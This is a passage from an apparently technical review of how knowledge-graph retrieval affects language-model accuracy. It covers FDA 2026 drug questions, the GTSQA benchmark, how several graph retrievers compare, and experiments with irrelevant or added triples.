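Real drug names often carry information, unlike invented ones. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru took 13 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2026 and asked models which one treats a given condition, with other recent drugs as the wrong options. Without the graph, the models averaged about 84% accuracy, even though most of them predate the approvals. The uses and dates below come from the FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026).

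| Drug | Approved | Use | Clue in the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxdrostat | 15 May | High blood pressure | "-drostat" |
| Tebipenem pivoxil | 17 June | Complicated urinary tract infections | "-penem", a family of antibiotics |
| Ensitrelvir | 29 May | Preventing COVID-19 after exposure | "-trelvir", a family of antivirals |
| Copper histidinate | 12 January | Menkes disease, a disorder of copper metabolism | "Copper" |
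| Pivekimab sunirine | 27 May | A rare blood cancer | None for this cancer |

The models reliably missed only one drug, pivekimab sunirine, which they got right once in 12 attempts. The agent and the simple lookup program both got it right. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru therefore widened their rule: a graph helps to the extent that a fact is neither in the training data nor inferable from clues such as a name.

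The names probably don't explain the whole 84%. The models were right about 83% of the time on tividenofusp alfa, a drug for Hunter syndrome, and about 50% of the time on navepegritide, a drug for a form of dwarfism. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru call such names opaque but say the models usually infer the answer anyway. Memory is a simpler explanation. HCPLive's *FDA News Recap* (2026) lists both drugs among those approved on the basis of trial data. Approval follows years of trials, so reports of those trials could have been in the training data long before the approval date. The researchers could have invented new drug names with the same endings to test whether the models were remembering or inferring.

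The multiple-choice format also makes the answer much easier to infer. A model that sees "baxdrostat" among the options can connect its ending with blood pressure. If a doctor asks, without listing options, which new drug was approved for high blood pressure, the model has to recall the name, and knowing what "-drostat" means won't produce it.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru have a commercial interest in the conclusion. They presented the graph database used in these tests in *Samyama* (2026), and Kunkunuru's *About the Project & Author* states that the company Samyama.ai sponsors and develops it. The flat MedQA results do little to promote the database, and the code is public. But they advise using graphs for private, recent and institutional data, and organizations with such data are the customers such a company would want. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it so far comes almost entirely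 from tests with fictional diseases.

### Public facts that still improved accuracy

Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness (2026), in *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization*, found a clear gain from giving models facts from DBpedia. Those facts come from Wikipedia, a standard source of training text, which suggests that a graph can help even with facts in the training data. They asked two models to judge 300 claims from FactKG, a set of true and false statements about entities in DBpedia. In the graph condition, the prompt contained every triple one hop from the entities in the claim, about 37 on average.

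| Model | Alone | With graph | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.67% | 84.33% | 63 | 25 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.67% | 84.00% | 49 | 21 |

But the two conditions differ in more than the triples. The graph prompt was strict, and it also included worked examples of step-by-step reasoning and an instruction to cite triples by number. The other prompt asked for a short explanation and encouraged an educated guess when a claim was vague. Since prompt wording alone can shift a no-graph baseline, some of the 9 to 13 points may not come from DBpedia. Upadhyay and colleagues did not test the same reasoning instructions without triples.

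A bigger concern is that some claims depend on how DBpedia uses a word. Seventy of the claims are "existence" claims, which state only that an entity has some property. One is "Keith Haring had a predecessor", which counts as false because DBpedia has no such entry for the artist. A model working from memory may interpret "predecessor" as an earlier artist who influenced him and answer "true", which is reasonable but doesn't match the answer key. The graph helps here by showing the model how DBpedia uses the word. Some existence claims do concern ordinary facts, such as Mo Courtney's religion, which the model lacked and the graph supplied.

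Existence claims account for 24 of GPT-4o-mini's net gain of 38 answers and 16 of GPT-4.1-mini's 28. On the other 230 claims, the gains shrink to about 6 and 5 percentage points. McNemar's test, which compares the number of answers corrected with the number made wrong, gives p-values of about 0.10 and 0.12, so chance could plausibly produce gains of this size. The study is therefore weaker evidence against the rule than its headline figures suggest.

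On the 89 claims that need more than one hop, GPT-4.1-mini scored 73.03% both with and without the graph, because adding the graph corrected nine answers and made nine others wrong. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest that the one-hop subgraphs may have left out the links these claims needed.

### Trained on, recallable and inferable

The rule treats "in the training data" as if it meant "known". In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to test separately whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can recall it. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, and had it either finish the sentence or answer a question about it. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two in the order the passage gives the fact and two in reverse. The order can matter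 because a model may know where Oasis played their first gig but fail when asked which band first played at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. Without step-by-step reasoning, they failed to recall a quarter to a third of all the facts. The definitions widen this gap somewhat, because a model can pass the storage test by succeeding at either of two tasks but must answer all four questions correctly to pass the recall test. The original passage might also help a model guess. Neither point easily explains why obscure facts were so much harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed. It could directly recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the popular pages but only 63.3% of those from the obscure ones.

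This leaves room for a graph to help with facts that were in the training data all along.

| Fact | In the training data? | Likely answer without a graph | Can a graph help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The standard drug for a common disease | Yes | Right, from memory | Hardly |
| A detail from a little-read Wikipedia page | Usually | Often wrong | Yes |
| Baxdrostat's use, as a multiple-choice question | Possibly | Right, from memory or the name | Hardly |
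| An invented drug's use | No | A guess | Yes |

A better version of Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's rule is that a graph helps when the model can't reliably produce the fact from the question as asked. This version fits all their results equally well, including those for the 24 known facts, which they chose because the models could recall them.

The recall explanation also fits the results on obscure Wikidata facts better. Cattaneo and colleagues found that triples raised GPT-5-mini from 31% to 78% on GTSQA, but only from 79% to 86% on Mintaka. Wikidata is public and overlaps heavily with Wikipedia, so many of the facts behind both sets were probably in the training data. If triples were redundant for facts in the training data, the gain on GTSQA should have been small. If the gain depends on recall, it should be larger where the model does worse alone, as it was. This is not proof, because nobody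 has checked GPT-5-mini's training data for these facts. About two thirds of GTSQA's questions also need more than one hop, so the model may sometimes have recalled each fact but failed to combine them.

Step-by-step reasoning, like a graph, can recover facts that a model has stored but can't recall. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of such facts in models designed for it, though GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro still failed to recall 11 to 12% of all the facts. Reasoning recovered at most 20% of the facts that a model had not stored, and it could not reveal what an invented drug treats.

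Calderon and colleagues also repeated their questions as multiple choice. Most models had more trouble with reversed questions when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could pick it from a list. MedQA questions are all multiple choice. A graph that adds nothing to a model's MedQA score might therefore still help a doctor who types in an open question, but the PrimeKG experiment did not test that.

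## How the choice of subgraph changes accuracy: tests with known supporting facts

MedQA does not list the facts that each question needs, so Mandarapu and Kunkunuru could not tell whether their searches of PrimeKG had found the right ones. Cattaneo and colleagues built a test set, GTSQA, that does list them. It has 32,099 questions about Wikidata, each with the exact triples that support its answer, so researchers can measure triple recall and precision as well as accuracy. One model answered 31% of the test questions correctly without a graph, and between 53% and 78% when given a subgraph, depending on which of four retrievers supplied it.

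### Writing questions from their own evidence

To create each question, a program picks a random entity and grows a connected subgraph of Wikidata around it, typically with 20 to 100 links. It favours entities with few links, so that the subgraph extends several hops instead of filling up with the neighbours of one hub. GPT-4.1 then receives the subgraph and an instruction to write a question that needs, for example, exactly two of its triples. It must also list those triples, the seed entities and the answer, and restate the question as a database query.

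One question is who composed the anthem of Tuvalu. Its query finds all the valid answers by returning every X for which the graph contains (Tuvalu, anthem, Y) and (Y, composer, X) for some Y. The researchers discarded a question if GPT-4.1's own answer was not among the query's results, or if a triple or seed entity that GPT-4.1 had listed did not contribute to those results. Only about 10 to 25% of the candidates remained. A different model then rewrote these in more natural English, for example by calling "the mother of the spouse of Ruprecht V of Nassau" his "mother-in-law".

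The query can't be used to check whether the English question means the same thing, so Cattaneo and colleagues had two people compare the two versions for each of 150 test questions. Both people said the versions matched or mostly matched for 92% of the questions, and they never both said the versions did not match. Some faulty questions probably remain, but too few to explain differences of 10 points or more between retrievers.

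Every seed entity in a test question is necessary, whereas about a quarter of the training questions have a redundant one. Suppose a question asks which instrument both Yehonatan Geffen's child and Francis Lickerish play. Wikidata lists guitar, piano and voice for Geffen's son Aviv, but only guitar for Lickerish, so a retriever could ignore Geffen and still find the full answer, guitar. The researchers detected such cases by rerunning each query with fewer seed entities and checking whether the same answers came back. However, a model that misses a seed entity in a test question can still guess the answer or score a hit by listing several candidates.

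The 1,622 test questions in GTSQA are harder than most questions people ask. About 70% name two or more seed entities, and 31% need three or more hops. 37% involve a relation that never occurs in the training questions, and 47% arrange seed entities and hops in a way that never occurs there. These questions are good for exposing differences between retrievers, but the average gain on them does not predict the gain for ordinary users.

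### Four ways to search the graph

The question about the spouse of France's president shows how the four retrievers work. All of them start from the seed entity, France.

In Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), *Think-on-Graph*, the language model is an agent that explores the graph one hop at a time:

1. The model receives the names of all the relations attached to France and keeps the most promising, such as "president".
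2. A program looks up the entities at the other end of those relations, and the model again keeps the most promising, such as Emmanuel Macron.
3. The model judges whether the paths found so far are enough to answer the question. They are not, so it repeats the first two steps from Macron and reaches Brigitte Macron through "spouse".
4. The model answers from the paths.

If the search reaches its maximum depth without finding enough information to answer, the model answers from memory alone. A search that keeps N options at each step, up to a depth of D hops, needs at most 2ND + D + 1 calls to the model. Cattaneo and colleagues used N = 5 and D = 4, which allows up to 45 calls for one question.

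*Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023) plans the whole route before it searches. A fine-tuned language model writes a few relation paths that might lead to the answer, such as "president, then spouse". A program follows each path from France and gives every match to the reader, the model that writes the final answer. The plan contains no names, so it still works after France elects a new president. But the planner relies on what it learned in training and can propose a relation that the graph doesn't have, in which case the search finds nothing.

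*Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) makes it impossible for a model to write a path that isn't in the graph. The system first collects every path within a fixed number of hops of the seed entities and stores them in a prefix tree, which shows which words can follow any given beginning. A fine-tuned model then writes paths one token at a time, and at each step the system sets the probability of any token that doesn't continue a stored path to zero. For example, after "France, president", the only possible continuation is "Emmanuel Macron". A more powerful general model reads several of these paths and gives the answer.

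The paper describes the result as "zero reasoning hallucination", but this means only that every path exists in the graph. The path from France across the border to Germany and on to its president, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, also exists, so the model can still write it. The tree also grows quickly as paths get longer. Cattaneo and colleagues found paths longer than two hops impractical, so in their test this retriever could not retrieve the full path for the 31% of questions that need three or more hops.

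SubgraphRAG doesn't build paths at all but scores each nearby triple separately. Li and colleagues give the scoring network embeddings of the question and of the triple's subject, relation and object, along with numbers that describe how far the subject and object are from the seed entities. To calculate these, the system gives each seed entity a 1 and every other entity a 0. In each round, an entity's new value is the average of the previous values of the entities that link to it. For the small graph about France, two rounds give:

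| Entity | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Emmanuel Macron | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Germany | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Brigitte Macron | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Frank-Walter Steinmeier | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Elke Büdenbender | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The position of the 1 shows the number of hops from France. A second set of values shows the number of hops against the direction of the links. The triple linking Emmanuel to Brigitte Macron gets the same distance numbers as the triple linking Germany to Steinmeier, and the question mentions both a spouse and a president. Only the text embeddings can distinguish the two triples. Because the network scores each triple on its own, it doesn't check whether the chosen triples connect. SubgraphRAG compensates by keeping many triples. Cattaneo and colleagues used a trained network for the distance calculation, also with two rounds, and kept the 200 best triples.

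### High recall beat high precision

GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, read the triples from every retriever.

| Retriever | Hits | Triple recall | Triple precision | Answer coverage | Triples per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 | – | – | – | – |
| Think-on-Graph | 53.0 | 32.8 | 7.0 | 36.1 | 8 |
| Graph-Constrained Reasoning | 56.6 | 40.7 | 27.2 | 47.1 | 7 |
| Reasoning on Graphs | 67.5 | 54.7 | 24.0 | 72.9 | 72 |
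| SubgraphRAG | 78.2 | 79.1 | 1.3 | 85.3 | 200 |

GPT-5-mini scored highest with SubgraphRAG, which had by far the lowest precision. A test question needs three triples on average, so a retriever that always returns 200 could not have a precision much above 1.5%, even if it found every needed triple. Reasoning on Graphs returned far fewer unneeded triples but missed almost half of the needed ones, and GPT-5-mini scored 11 points lower with it. Leaving out a needed triple evidently lowered this model's score more than adding dozens of unneeded ones.

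Cattaneo and colleagues also varied how many triples SubgraphRAG kept. GPT-5-mini continued to improve up to 500 triples, while smaller models stopped improving sooner. Longer lists contain more of the needed triples but also more irrelevant ones, so measuring how much the irrelevant ones reduce accuracy would require an experiment that varies only those.

The choice of reader also affects how much SubgraphRAG's high recall helps. The next table adds Cattaneo and colleagues' results for the older GPT-4o-mini and results for the full-size GPT-5 from *UltRAG* (Georgiev, Naidu and colleagues, 2026).

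| Reader | Alone | Reasoning on Graphs | SubgraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.9 | 57.6 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 31.4 | 67.5 | 78.2 |
| GPT-5 | 46.4 | 76.5 | 84.3 |

With GPT-4o-mini, SubgraphRAG leads Reasoning on Graphs by only 4 points. A better reader model needs the triples less but also uses them better, so the gain from SubgraphRAG doesn't shrink steadily as the reader improves. The gain is 41 points for GPT-4o-mini, 47 for GPT-5-mini and 38 for GPT-5.

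The order of the weaker retrievers is less certain. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Clearing the FoG*, also tested them on GTSQA with GPT-4o-mini. Graph-Constrained Reasoning scored 37.5%, compared with 49.9% in Cattaneo and colleagues' test with the same reader, and ranked below Think-on-Graph instead of above it. Sun, Zhao and colleagues used a stricter measure, Hits@1, but that alone would not explain why the order changed. SubgraphRAG still beat Reasoning on Graphs, by 3.5 points, when a 7-billion-parameter model read the triples.

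An agent can answer correctly without finding the answer in the graph, so accuracy alone can give the graph too much credit. Think-on-Graph led to a correct answer on 53.0% of questions but retrieved one on only 36.1%. On at least 16.9% of questions, almost a third of those answered correctly, GPT-5-mini supplied the answer from memory or worked it out from incomplete evidence. Sun, Zhao and colleagues found the same problem in a related agent, Plan-on-Graph, where at least 9% of the correct answers were not in anything the agent retrieved. Anyone checking such an answer against the graph would find no support for it.

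Exact-match scoring favours answers copied from the graph, because they use the same spelling as the answer key. When Cattaneo and colleagues had a language model judge the answers instead, GPT-5-mini on its own rose from 31.4% to 36.2%, and GPT-5-mini with SubgraphRAG rose from 78.2% to 79.5%. The gain from SubgraphRAG fell from 47 points to 43, so spelling accounts for little of it.

### Questions that join three or more entities

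All the retrievers did badly on questions that join three or more seed entities, even when the answer is only one hop from each. One question names a director, two actors and a director of photography and asks which musical film they all worked on. Each of the four may have worked on dozens of films, but only the right one connects to all of them. Path-based retrievers and agents search from each person largely independently, so they have no good way to favour a film that the four share.

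Retrievers often return the answer without the facts that identify it. In one worked example from Cattaneo and colleagues, the question is which genre the artist Johan Georg Schwartze shares with a painting by Alexander Ivanov in the Russian Museum. Identifying the answer, landscape art, takes four triples: Schwartze's genre, and the painting's creator, museum and genre.

| Retriever | Needed triples found | "Landscape art" retrieved? | GPT-5-mini's answer |
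|---|---|---|---|
| Think-on-Graph | 0 of 4 | No | Wrong |
| Graph-Constrained Reasoning | 1 of 4 | Yes | Wrong |
| SubgraphRAG | 3 of 4 | Yes | Wrong |
| Reasoning on Graphs | 4 of 4 | Yes | Right |

Graph-Constrained Reasoning followed paths only from Schwartze and returned his two genres, landscape art and portrait. The prompt therefore contained the answer, but no fact showing which of the two genres the painting shared. SubgraphRAG identified the painting but missed its genre, which is one hop beyond where the paths from Ivanov and the museum meet. By the published counts, fewer than 1% of the training questions have this structure. Reasoning on Graphs happened to plan a path from each seed entity to a genre, and those paths retrieved all the facts needed.

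Across retrievers and question types, triple recall had a correlation of 0.97 with GPT-5-mini's Hits, and answer coverage was a clearly weaker predictor of accuracy.

A different weakness of Reasoning on Graphs is that it handles relations poorly when they were not in its training questions. Another test question is who wrote the words of the national anthem of the country where the Nauru reed warbler lives. Without retrieved triples, GPT-5-mini named the right country and anthem but the wrong lyricist. The path to the answer starts with the relation "endemic to", which is not in the training questions. The planner proposed "country of origin" and "native bird", the second of which is not a relation in the graph, and retrieved no triples. Graph-Constrained Reasoning could generate only relations that exist in the graph, so it reached the anthem, but its two-hop limit kept it from reaching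 the lyricist. SubgraphRAG ranked the three needed triples 5th, 8th and 9th, and GPT-5-mini answered correctly with them.

Most of these failures do not show up on older test sets. None of the test questions in WebQSP needs more than two hops, and almost two thirds need only one. Of the retrievers Cattaneo and colleagues compared, Graph-Constrained Reasoning has the best published score on WebQSP, 92.2%, because its two-hop limit does not hurt its performance there.

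### Right answers by the wrong route

Before GTSQA, researchers who trained a retriever usually knew the right answer to each training question but not the triples that led to it, so they used the shortest paths from the seed entities to the answer instead. Li and colleagues trained the original SubgraphRAG this way, and both path-based systems used the same method.

A shortest path can reach the right answer for the wrong reason. Cattaneo and colleagues give the question "What is the canonization status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild?" The correct route has three hops:

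- (Gregory the Illuminator, child, St. Vrtanes I)
- (St. Vrtanes I, child, St. Husik I)
- (St. Husik I, canonization status, saint)

But Gregory is also a saint, so the shortest path is a single triple, (Gregory the Illuminator, canonization status, saint). This triple gives the right answer but describes Gregory instead of his grandchild. A retriever trained on this example learns to look up the grandfather, which will give a false answer for any saint whose grandchild was not a saint. The error doesn't lower the Hits score, because "saint" is correct either way.

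Some shortcuts are harmless. To find out which country the village of Nieuw-Weerdinge is in, a retriever can go through the municipality of Emmen or use the direct link to the Netherlands, and both are valid. But shortest paths overlap too little with the true triples to be a good substitute for them, at least for longer questions.

| Hops needed | Needed triples that lie on a shortest path | Shortest-path triples that are needed |
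|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 91% |
| 2 | 90% | 53% |
| 3 | 55% | 30% |
| 4 | 28% | 13% |

For a four-hop question, the shortest paths contain 100 triples on average, because many routes of the same length lead to the answer. Cattaneo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini all the triples on the shortest paths for each test question. The correct answer was always among them, but accuracy fell sharply as the number of hops rose. The test set contains only questions that GPT-4o-mini answered correctly from the true triples, so the difficulty of long questions can't explain the drop.

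The researchers retrained three retrievers on the true triples instead, and all three improved. One of them is SR, an older system that predicts a path one relation at a time.

| Retriever | Hits, trained on shortest paths | Hits, trained on true triples | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR | 45.3 | 51.8 | 14% |
| Reasoning on Graphs | 64.2 | 67.5 | 5% |
| SubgraphRAG | 75.1 | 78.2 | 4% |

The gains are between 3 and 6 points, and their 95% confidence intervals all exclude zero. They come mainly from multi-hop questions. For one-hop questions, where the shortest path is nearly always the right one, the training data made almost no difference. Reasoning on Graphs also became much more selective, with its precision rising from 10% to 24%.

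Agents benefit from similar training. Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two versions of an agent with 4 billion parameters. Both versions earned rewards for correct answers and valid searches, and one also earned a reward the first time it retrieved each needed triple. The extra reward raised triple recall on GTSQA from 51% to 59% and Hits@1 from 47.0% to 50.5%. Because the two versions differed only in the reward, this is good evidence that training a system to find the supporting facts also makes its answers more accurate.

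### Searching a larger graph

The scores so far come from a simplified search. Most of these retrievers can't process all of Wikidata, so Cattaneo and colleagues prepared a smaller graph for each question, with up to 30,000 links near the seed entities. If this step removed a needed triple, they put it back. They also added other paths with the same sequence of relations, so that retrievers couldn't simply learn to recognise the restored triples. In principle, every retriever could therefore have found all the triples it needed.

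Georgiev and colleagues, who include the three researchers behind GTSQA, removed this guarantee and used larger graphs. They also tested their own system, UltRAG, in which GPT-5 writes a query such as "France, president, spouse" and a neural network runs it on the graph. An ordinary database returns nothing if a link is missing or the query uses a slightly wrong relation. The network instead gives every entity a probability of being the answer, and GPT-5 chooses from the 50 most likely. GPT-5 was the reader for all three systems.

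| Search | Reasoning on Graphs | SubgraphRAG | UltRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared graphs, needed triples guaranteed | 76.5 | 84.3 | 92.7 |
| Larger graphs, no guarantee | 72.6 | 74.0 | 90.8 |
| Graphs drawn from all of Wikidata, no guarantee | 62.6 | 63.3 | 86.7 |
| The same, but the system must find the seed entities | 60.6 | 58.6 | 72.9 |

SubgraphRAG's lead over Reasoning on Graphs shrinks from 8 points to about 1 and then disappears. One likely reason is that it has to choose its 200 links from a much larger pool, up to 500,000 in these tests. But the second row changes both the size of the graph and the guarantee, so the results don't show how much each one matters. The retrievers had also been trained on the smaller graph before the researchers tested them on all of Wikidata.

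The last row is closest to real use because it starts from only the question. GPT-5 alone scored 46.4%, so SubgraphRAG gains 12 points there, compared with 38 on the prepared graphs, while UltRAG still gains 27. UltRAG's success also qualifies the earlier finding about triple recall, because it gives the model candidate answers with probabilities and no triples. A program can follow the chain of facts in the model's place, but the model then has no retrieved facts to cite for its answer.

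### Questions the model already answers well

GTSQA is difficult for a model without a graph, so it leaves much more room for improvement than Mintaka does. Cattaneo and colleagues tested their GTSQA-trained retrievers on Mintaka, again with GPT-5-mini as the reader.

| Retriever's training | Reasoning on Graphs | SubgraphRAG |
|---|---|---|
| GTSQA only | 79.7 | 85.8 |
| GTSQA, then a tenth of Mintaka's training questions | 79.4 | 86.0 |
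| All of Mintaka's training questions | 79.9 | 86.1 |

GPT-5-mini scored 79.1% alone. Training on Mintaka hardly helped either retriever, so unfamiliar questions probably didn't hold Reasoning on Graphs back. But Mintaka doesn't list the triples needed to answer each question, so training on it had to rely on a substitute such as shortest paths, and better training data might have helped more.

The gain in percentage points had to be smaller on Mintaka, because the model missed only 21% of the questions without the graph, but the graph also removed a smaller share of the errors. SubgraphRAG cut the share of questions without a correct answer by about two thirds on GTSQA, from 69% to 22%, and by about one third on Mintaka, from 21% to 14%. Reasoning on Graphs removed about half of the errors on GTSQA and almost none on Mintaka. An average retriever may therefore not help a model that already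 does well, while a better one can still correct a useful number of answers.

High accuracy without the graph may not be the only reason Reasoning on Graphs did nothing for GPT-5-mini on Mintaka. On KGQAGen-10k, another set of Wikidata questions, GPT-5 scored 68% alone. When Georgiev and colleagues had the systems find the seed entities and search graphs drawn from all of Wikidata, Reasoning on Graphs raised this to 82%, removing almost half of the errors, and SubgraphRAG raised it to 77%. A language model wrote the KGQAGen-10k questions from Wikidata triples, as with GTSQA, so the graph almost certainly contained the facts they needed. Some of Mintaka's human-written questions may depend on facts that Wikidata lacks or stores in an awkward form.

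## Irrelevant triples, absent answers and the order to use only the supplied facts

The retrievers that Cattaneo and colleagues compared differed in several ways. SubgraphRAG found more of the needed triples than the other retrievers, but also returned more irrelevant ones. Canedo separated these factors by constructing subgraphs from known answers and changing one thing at a time. Irrelevant triples made almost no difference as long as the prompt kept the triples that lead to the answer. The instruction to use only the supplied facts made a large difference. Canedo at first concluded that graphs harm answers to difficult questions, because one comparison had mixed two instructions.

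The experiments used 125 questions about Wikidata. The 82 from the LC-QuAD 2.0 set need one or two hops, and the 43 from QALD-10 need three or more. Each subgraph normally had 50 triples, made up of the answer path (the triples that the question's formal query passes through) and true facts about nearby entities. The six models were GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

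### Replacing the irrelevant triples

In the main test of relevance, every prompt was strict, had the same number of triples and kept the answer path. Canedo replaced a growing share of the other triples with triples from another question's subgraph. For a question about France's president, facts about a Korean university might replace facts about France's capital and borders.

| Share of the other triples replaced | Token F1 | Accuracy of cited evidence |
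|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.579 | 0.914 |
| 25% | 0.584 | 0.902 |
| 50% | 0.583 | 0.893 |
| 100% | 0.583 | 0.888 |

Replacing all of them changed F1 by +0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.019 to +0.031, so a loss of much more than 0.02 is unlikely. F1 was also flat on the 48 questions that the models could not answer unaided, where it changed by +0.015, with a wider interval from −0.035 to +0.066. This subset matters because a model that can answer from parametric knowledge can ignore the triples, which could have hidden a loss in the full set.

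The accuracy of cited evidence is the share of a model's cited triples that match a triple in the supplied subgraph. Canedo interprets its fall as models citing irrelevant triples slightly more often. However, an irrelevant triple copied correctly from the prompt counts as a match, so the fall could also mean that models misquoted or invented slightly more of their evidence. Either problem would matter to anyone checking an answer against its sources, and F1 doesn't measure either.

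The flat result has several limits. Canedo uses "precision" for the share of triples that come from the question's own neighbourhood, which fell from 1.00 to 0.51. The share of triples that were needed, which is the usual meaning of precision, stayed at about one half because the answer path took up 23 of the 50 triples on average. The test therefore compares two kinds of irrelevant triple and can't show whether irrelevant triples are worse than none. Real prompts can also contain a much smaller share of needed triples. On GTSQA, fewer than three of SubgraphRAG's 200 triples were needed.

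The unrelated triples in each prompt also came from a single other question, so they form a coherent block about another subject. Such a block may be easier to ignore than errors scattered over many subjects. The test covered only four of the six models.

### Adding more triples

Canedo tested the effect of irrelevant triples by giving the models either the answer path alone or the path with enough nearby facts to reach 25 or 50 triples. On the 77 questions that all three conditions shared, F1 was 0.752 with the path alone, 0.737 with 25 triples and 0.730 with 50, and chance could explain the differences. The scores on each condition's full set of questions were 0.591, 0.737 and 0.649, but these are not directly comparable because the program skipped some questions at some sizes. This left the 25-triple condition with easier questions that averaged 1.5 hops instead of 2.1.

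In a separate experiment with all 125 questions, increasing the number of triples from 50 to 200 raised F1 by only 0.007. The order of the triples made no measurable difference either. Even with 200 triples, models did about as well when the answer path was scattered at random through the list as when it came first.

Adding triples could still lower scores slightly. The 95% interval for the change in score from the path alone to 25 triples runs from −0.075 to +0.029. In another of Canedo's experiments, models also scored lower with the full subgraph (0.578) than with the path alone (0.604).

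Other researchers found that extra material helped little or did harm. In *Is GraphRAG Needed?*, Chen, Razkenari and colleagues (2026) asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet medical questions written by people, some with more than a dozen correct answers. Their system retrieved 20 documents, each describing a drug, disease, gene or similar entity, then added paths from PrimeKG around those entities. They widened the graph search by starting from more entities and following more paths.

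| Graph search | Correct answers retrieved | Correct answers the model gave | First answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 entities, up to 100 paths | 77.5% | 48.2% | 63.3% |
| 5 entities, up to 500 paths | 79.6% | 47.9% | 64.2% |
| 20 entities, up to 100 paths | 79.2% | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| 20 entities, up to 500 paths | 83.5% | 47.9% | 60.6% |

The widest search retrieved 6 percentage points more of the correct answers than the narrowest, but the model did not give more correct answers. The last column is less informative because its percentages are consistent with a test of 109 questions, so the drop from 66.1% to 60.6% would be a difference of six questions.

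With the widest search, the prompts contained 237 correct answers, and the model gave 136 of them. It gave 86% of those in the first tenth of the text, but only 26% of those between 30% and 40% of the way through. Chen and colleagues suggest that models use the later parts of a long prompt less well. But the documents came before the graph triples, and the search probably ranked the most obvious answers first, so an answer's position partly reflects how relevant it looked.

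The wording of the questions also affected the results. One question asked for "an investigational" drug of a certain type that researchers had studied for high blood pressure. All 14 correct drugs were in the prompt, and the model named one, which is a reasonable reply to a question in the singular. So part of the gap between the answers retrieved and the answers given comes from scoring answers against complete lists.

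*DAGR* (Six, Dufraisse and de Chalendar, 2025) used much weaker models, LLaMA 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The system splits a question into simpler ones, retrieves a small connected subgraph for each and merges the results. Retrieving more nodes and links helped the larger model only marginally. The smaller model became less accurate when the system selected more than five nodes for each simpler question.

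Six and colleagues blame noise from irrelevant nodes, but they also limited the input text to 512 tokens. If the larger graphs exceeded that limit, some needed triples may never have reached the model as text, and the problem would be lost information rather than distraction.

### Length, reader or similarity?

The choice of reader has the clearest effect. Li and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini growing lists of triples from the same retriever. Llama's accuracy fell considerably as the lists grew, while GPT-4o-mini's rose. On CWQ, a set of mostly multi-hop questions about Freebase, GPT-4o-mini scored 62.0% Hits with 100 triples, 63.5% with 200 and 65.0% with 500. Cattaneo and colleagues found that stronger readers also made better use of long lists on GTSQA. In both studies the readers received the same triples, so differences in the triples can't explain why one model gained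 and another did not.

Tests with documents had similar results. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 became much less accurate as the share of irrelevant or inaccurate documents rose to 80%, while GPT-4o-mini's accuracy held steady.

One result seems to contradict this. *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought* (2024) reports that ChatGPT lost more accuracy than two smaller Vicuna models when the researchers deleted nodes from a subgraph or replaced them at random. But these changes can remove or falsify the facts needed for the answer, and the ability to ignore irrelevant text helps little when that happens. ChatGPT also started from a higher score, so its accuracy had more room to fall.

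The amount of text probably also matters, at least when prompts are much longer than Canedo's. Fifty triples in plain text took about 640 tokens, so 200 would take roughly 2,600. The widest prompts that Chen and colleagues analysed averaged about 15,000 tokens. Their result is unlikely to be due to a weak model, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet is far more capable than Llama 3.1 8B. The difference in length could also explain why the position of an answer seemed to matter in their test, while the order of the triples made no difference in Canedo's.

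Chen and colleagues have some further evidence about length from agents that searched only the documents. One agent ended its search with 87 documents, about 67,000 tokens, and its first answer was correct 60.6% of the time. Another ended with 219 documents and 128,000 tokens. It retrieved more of the correct answers (94.4% against 86.0%), but its first answer was correct only 54.1% of the time. The second agent also planned its searches differently, so length may not be the only cause.

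Similarity is the least tested explanation. F1 stayed flat when unrelated triples replaced nearby ones, but this is weak evidence that similarity doesn't matter, because Canedo took the nearby triples from around the question's entities without choosing them for their resemblance to the question. A real retriever returns triples that resemble the question. If the question asks for the spouse of France's president, the facts that Frank-Walter Steinmeier is Germany's president and that Elke Büdenbender is his wife are more likely to mislead a model than the fact that Paris is France's capital. A better test would keep the answer path and replace the other triples with ones that have the same relations but concern other countries.

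Hits can also rise when a longer list of triples does harm. For CWQ questions whose answers are in the graph, going from 100 triples to 500 raised GPT-4o-mini's Hits from 70.0% to 72.8%. Li and colleagues also calculated a score from 0 to 100 that rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and treats a refusal as neutral. It fell from 64.2 to 62.8. The changes are small, but they show how a model that lists more candidate answers can score more hits while also giving more wrong ones.

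### Replacing the whole subgraph

The answer path matters much more than the triples around it. In another experiment, Canedo replaced each question's entire subgraph with one from a different question, so the triples were still true but irrelevant.

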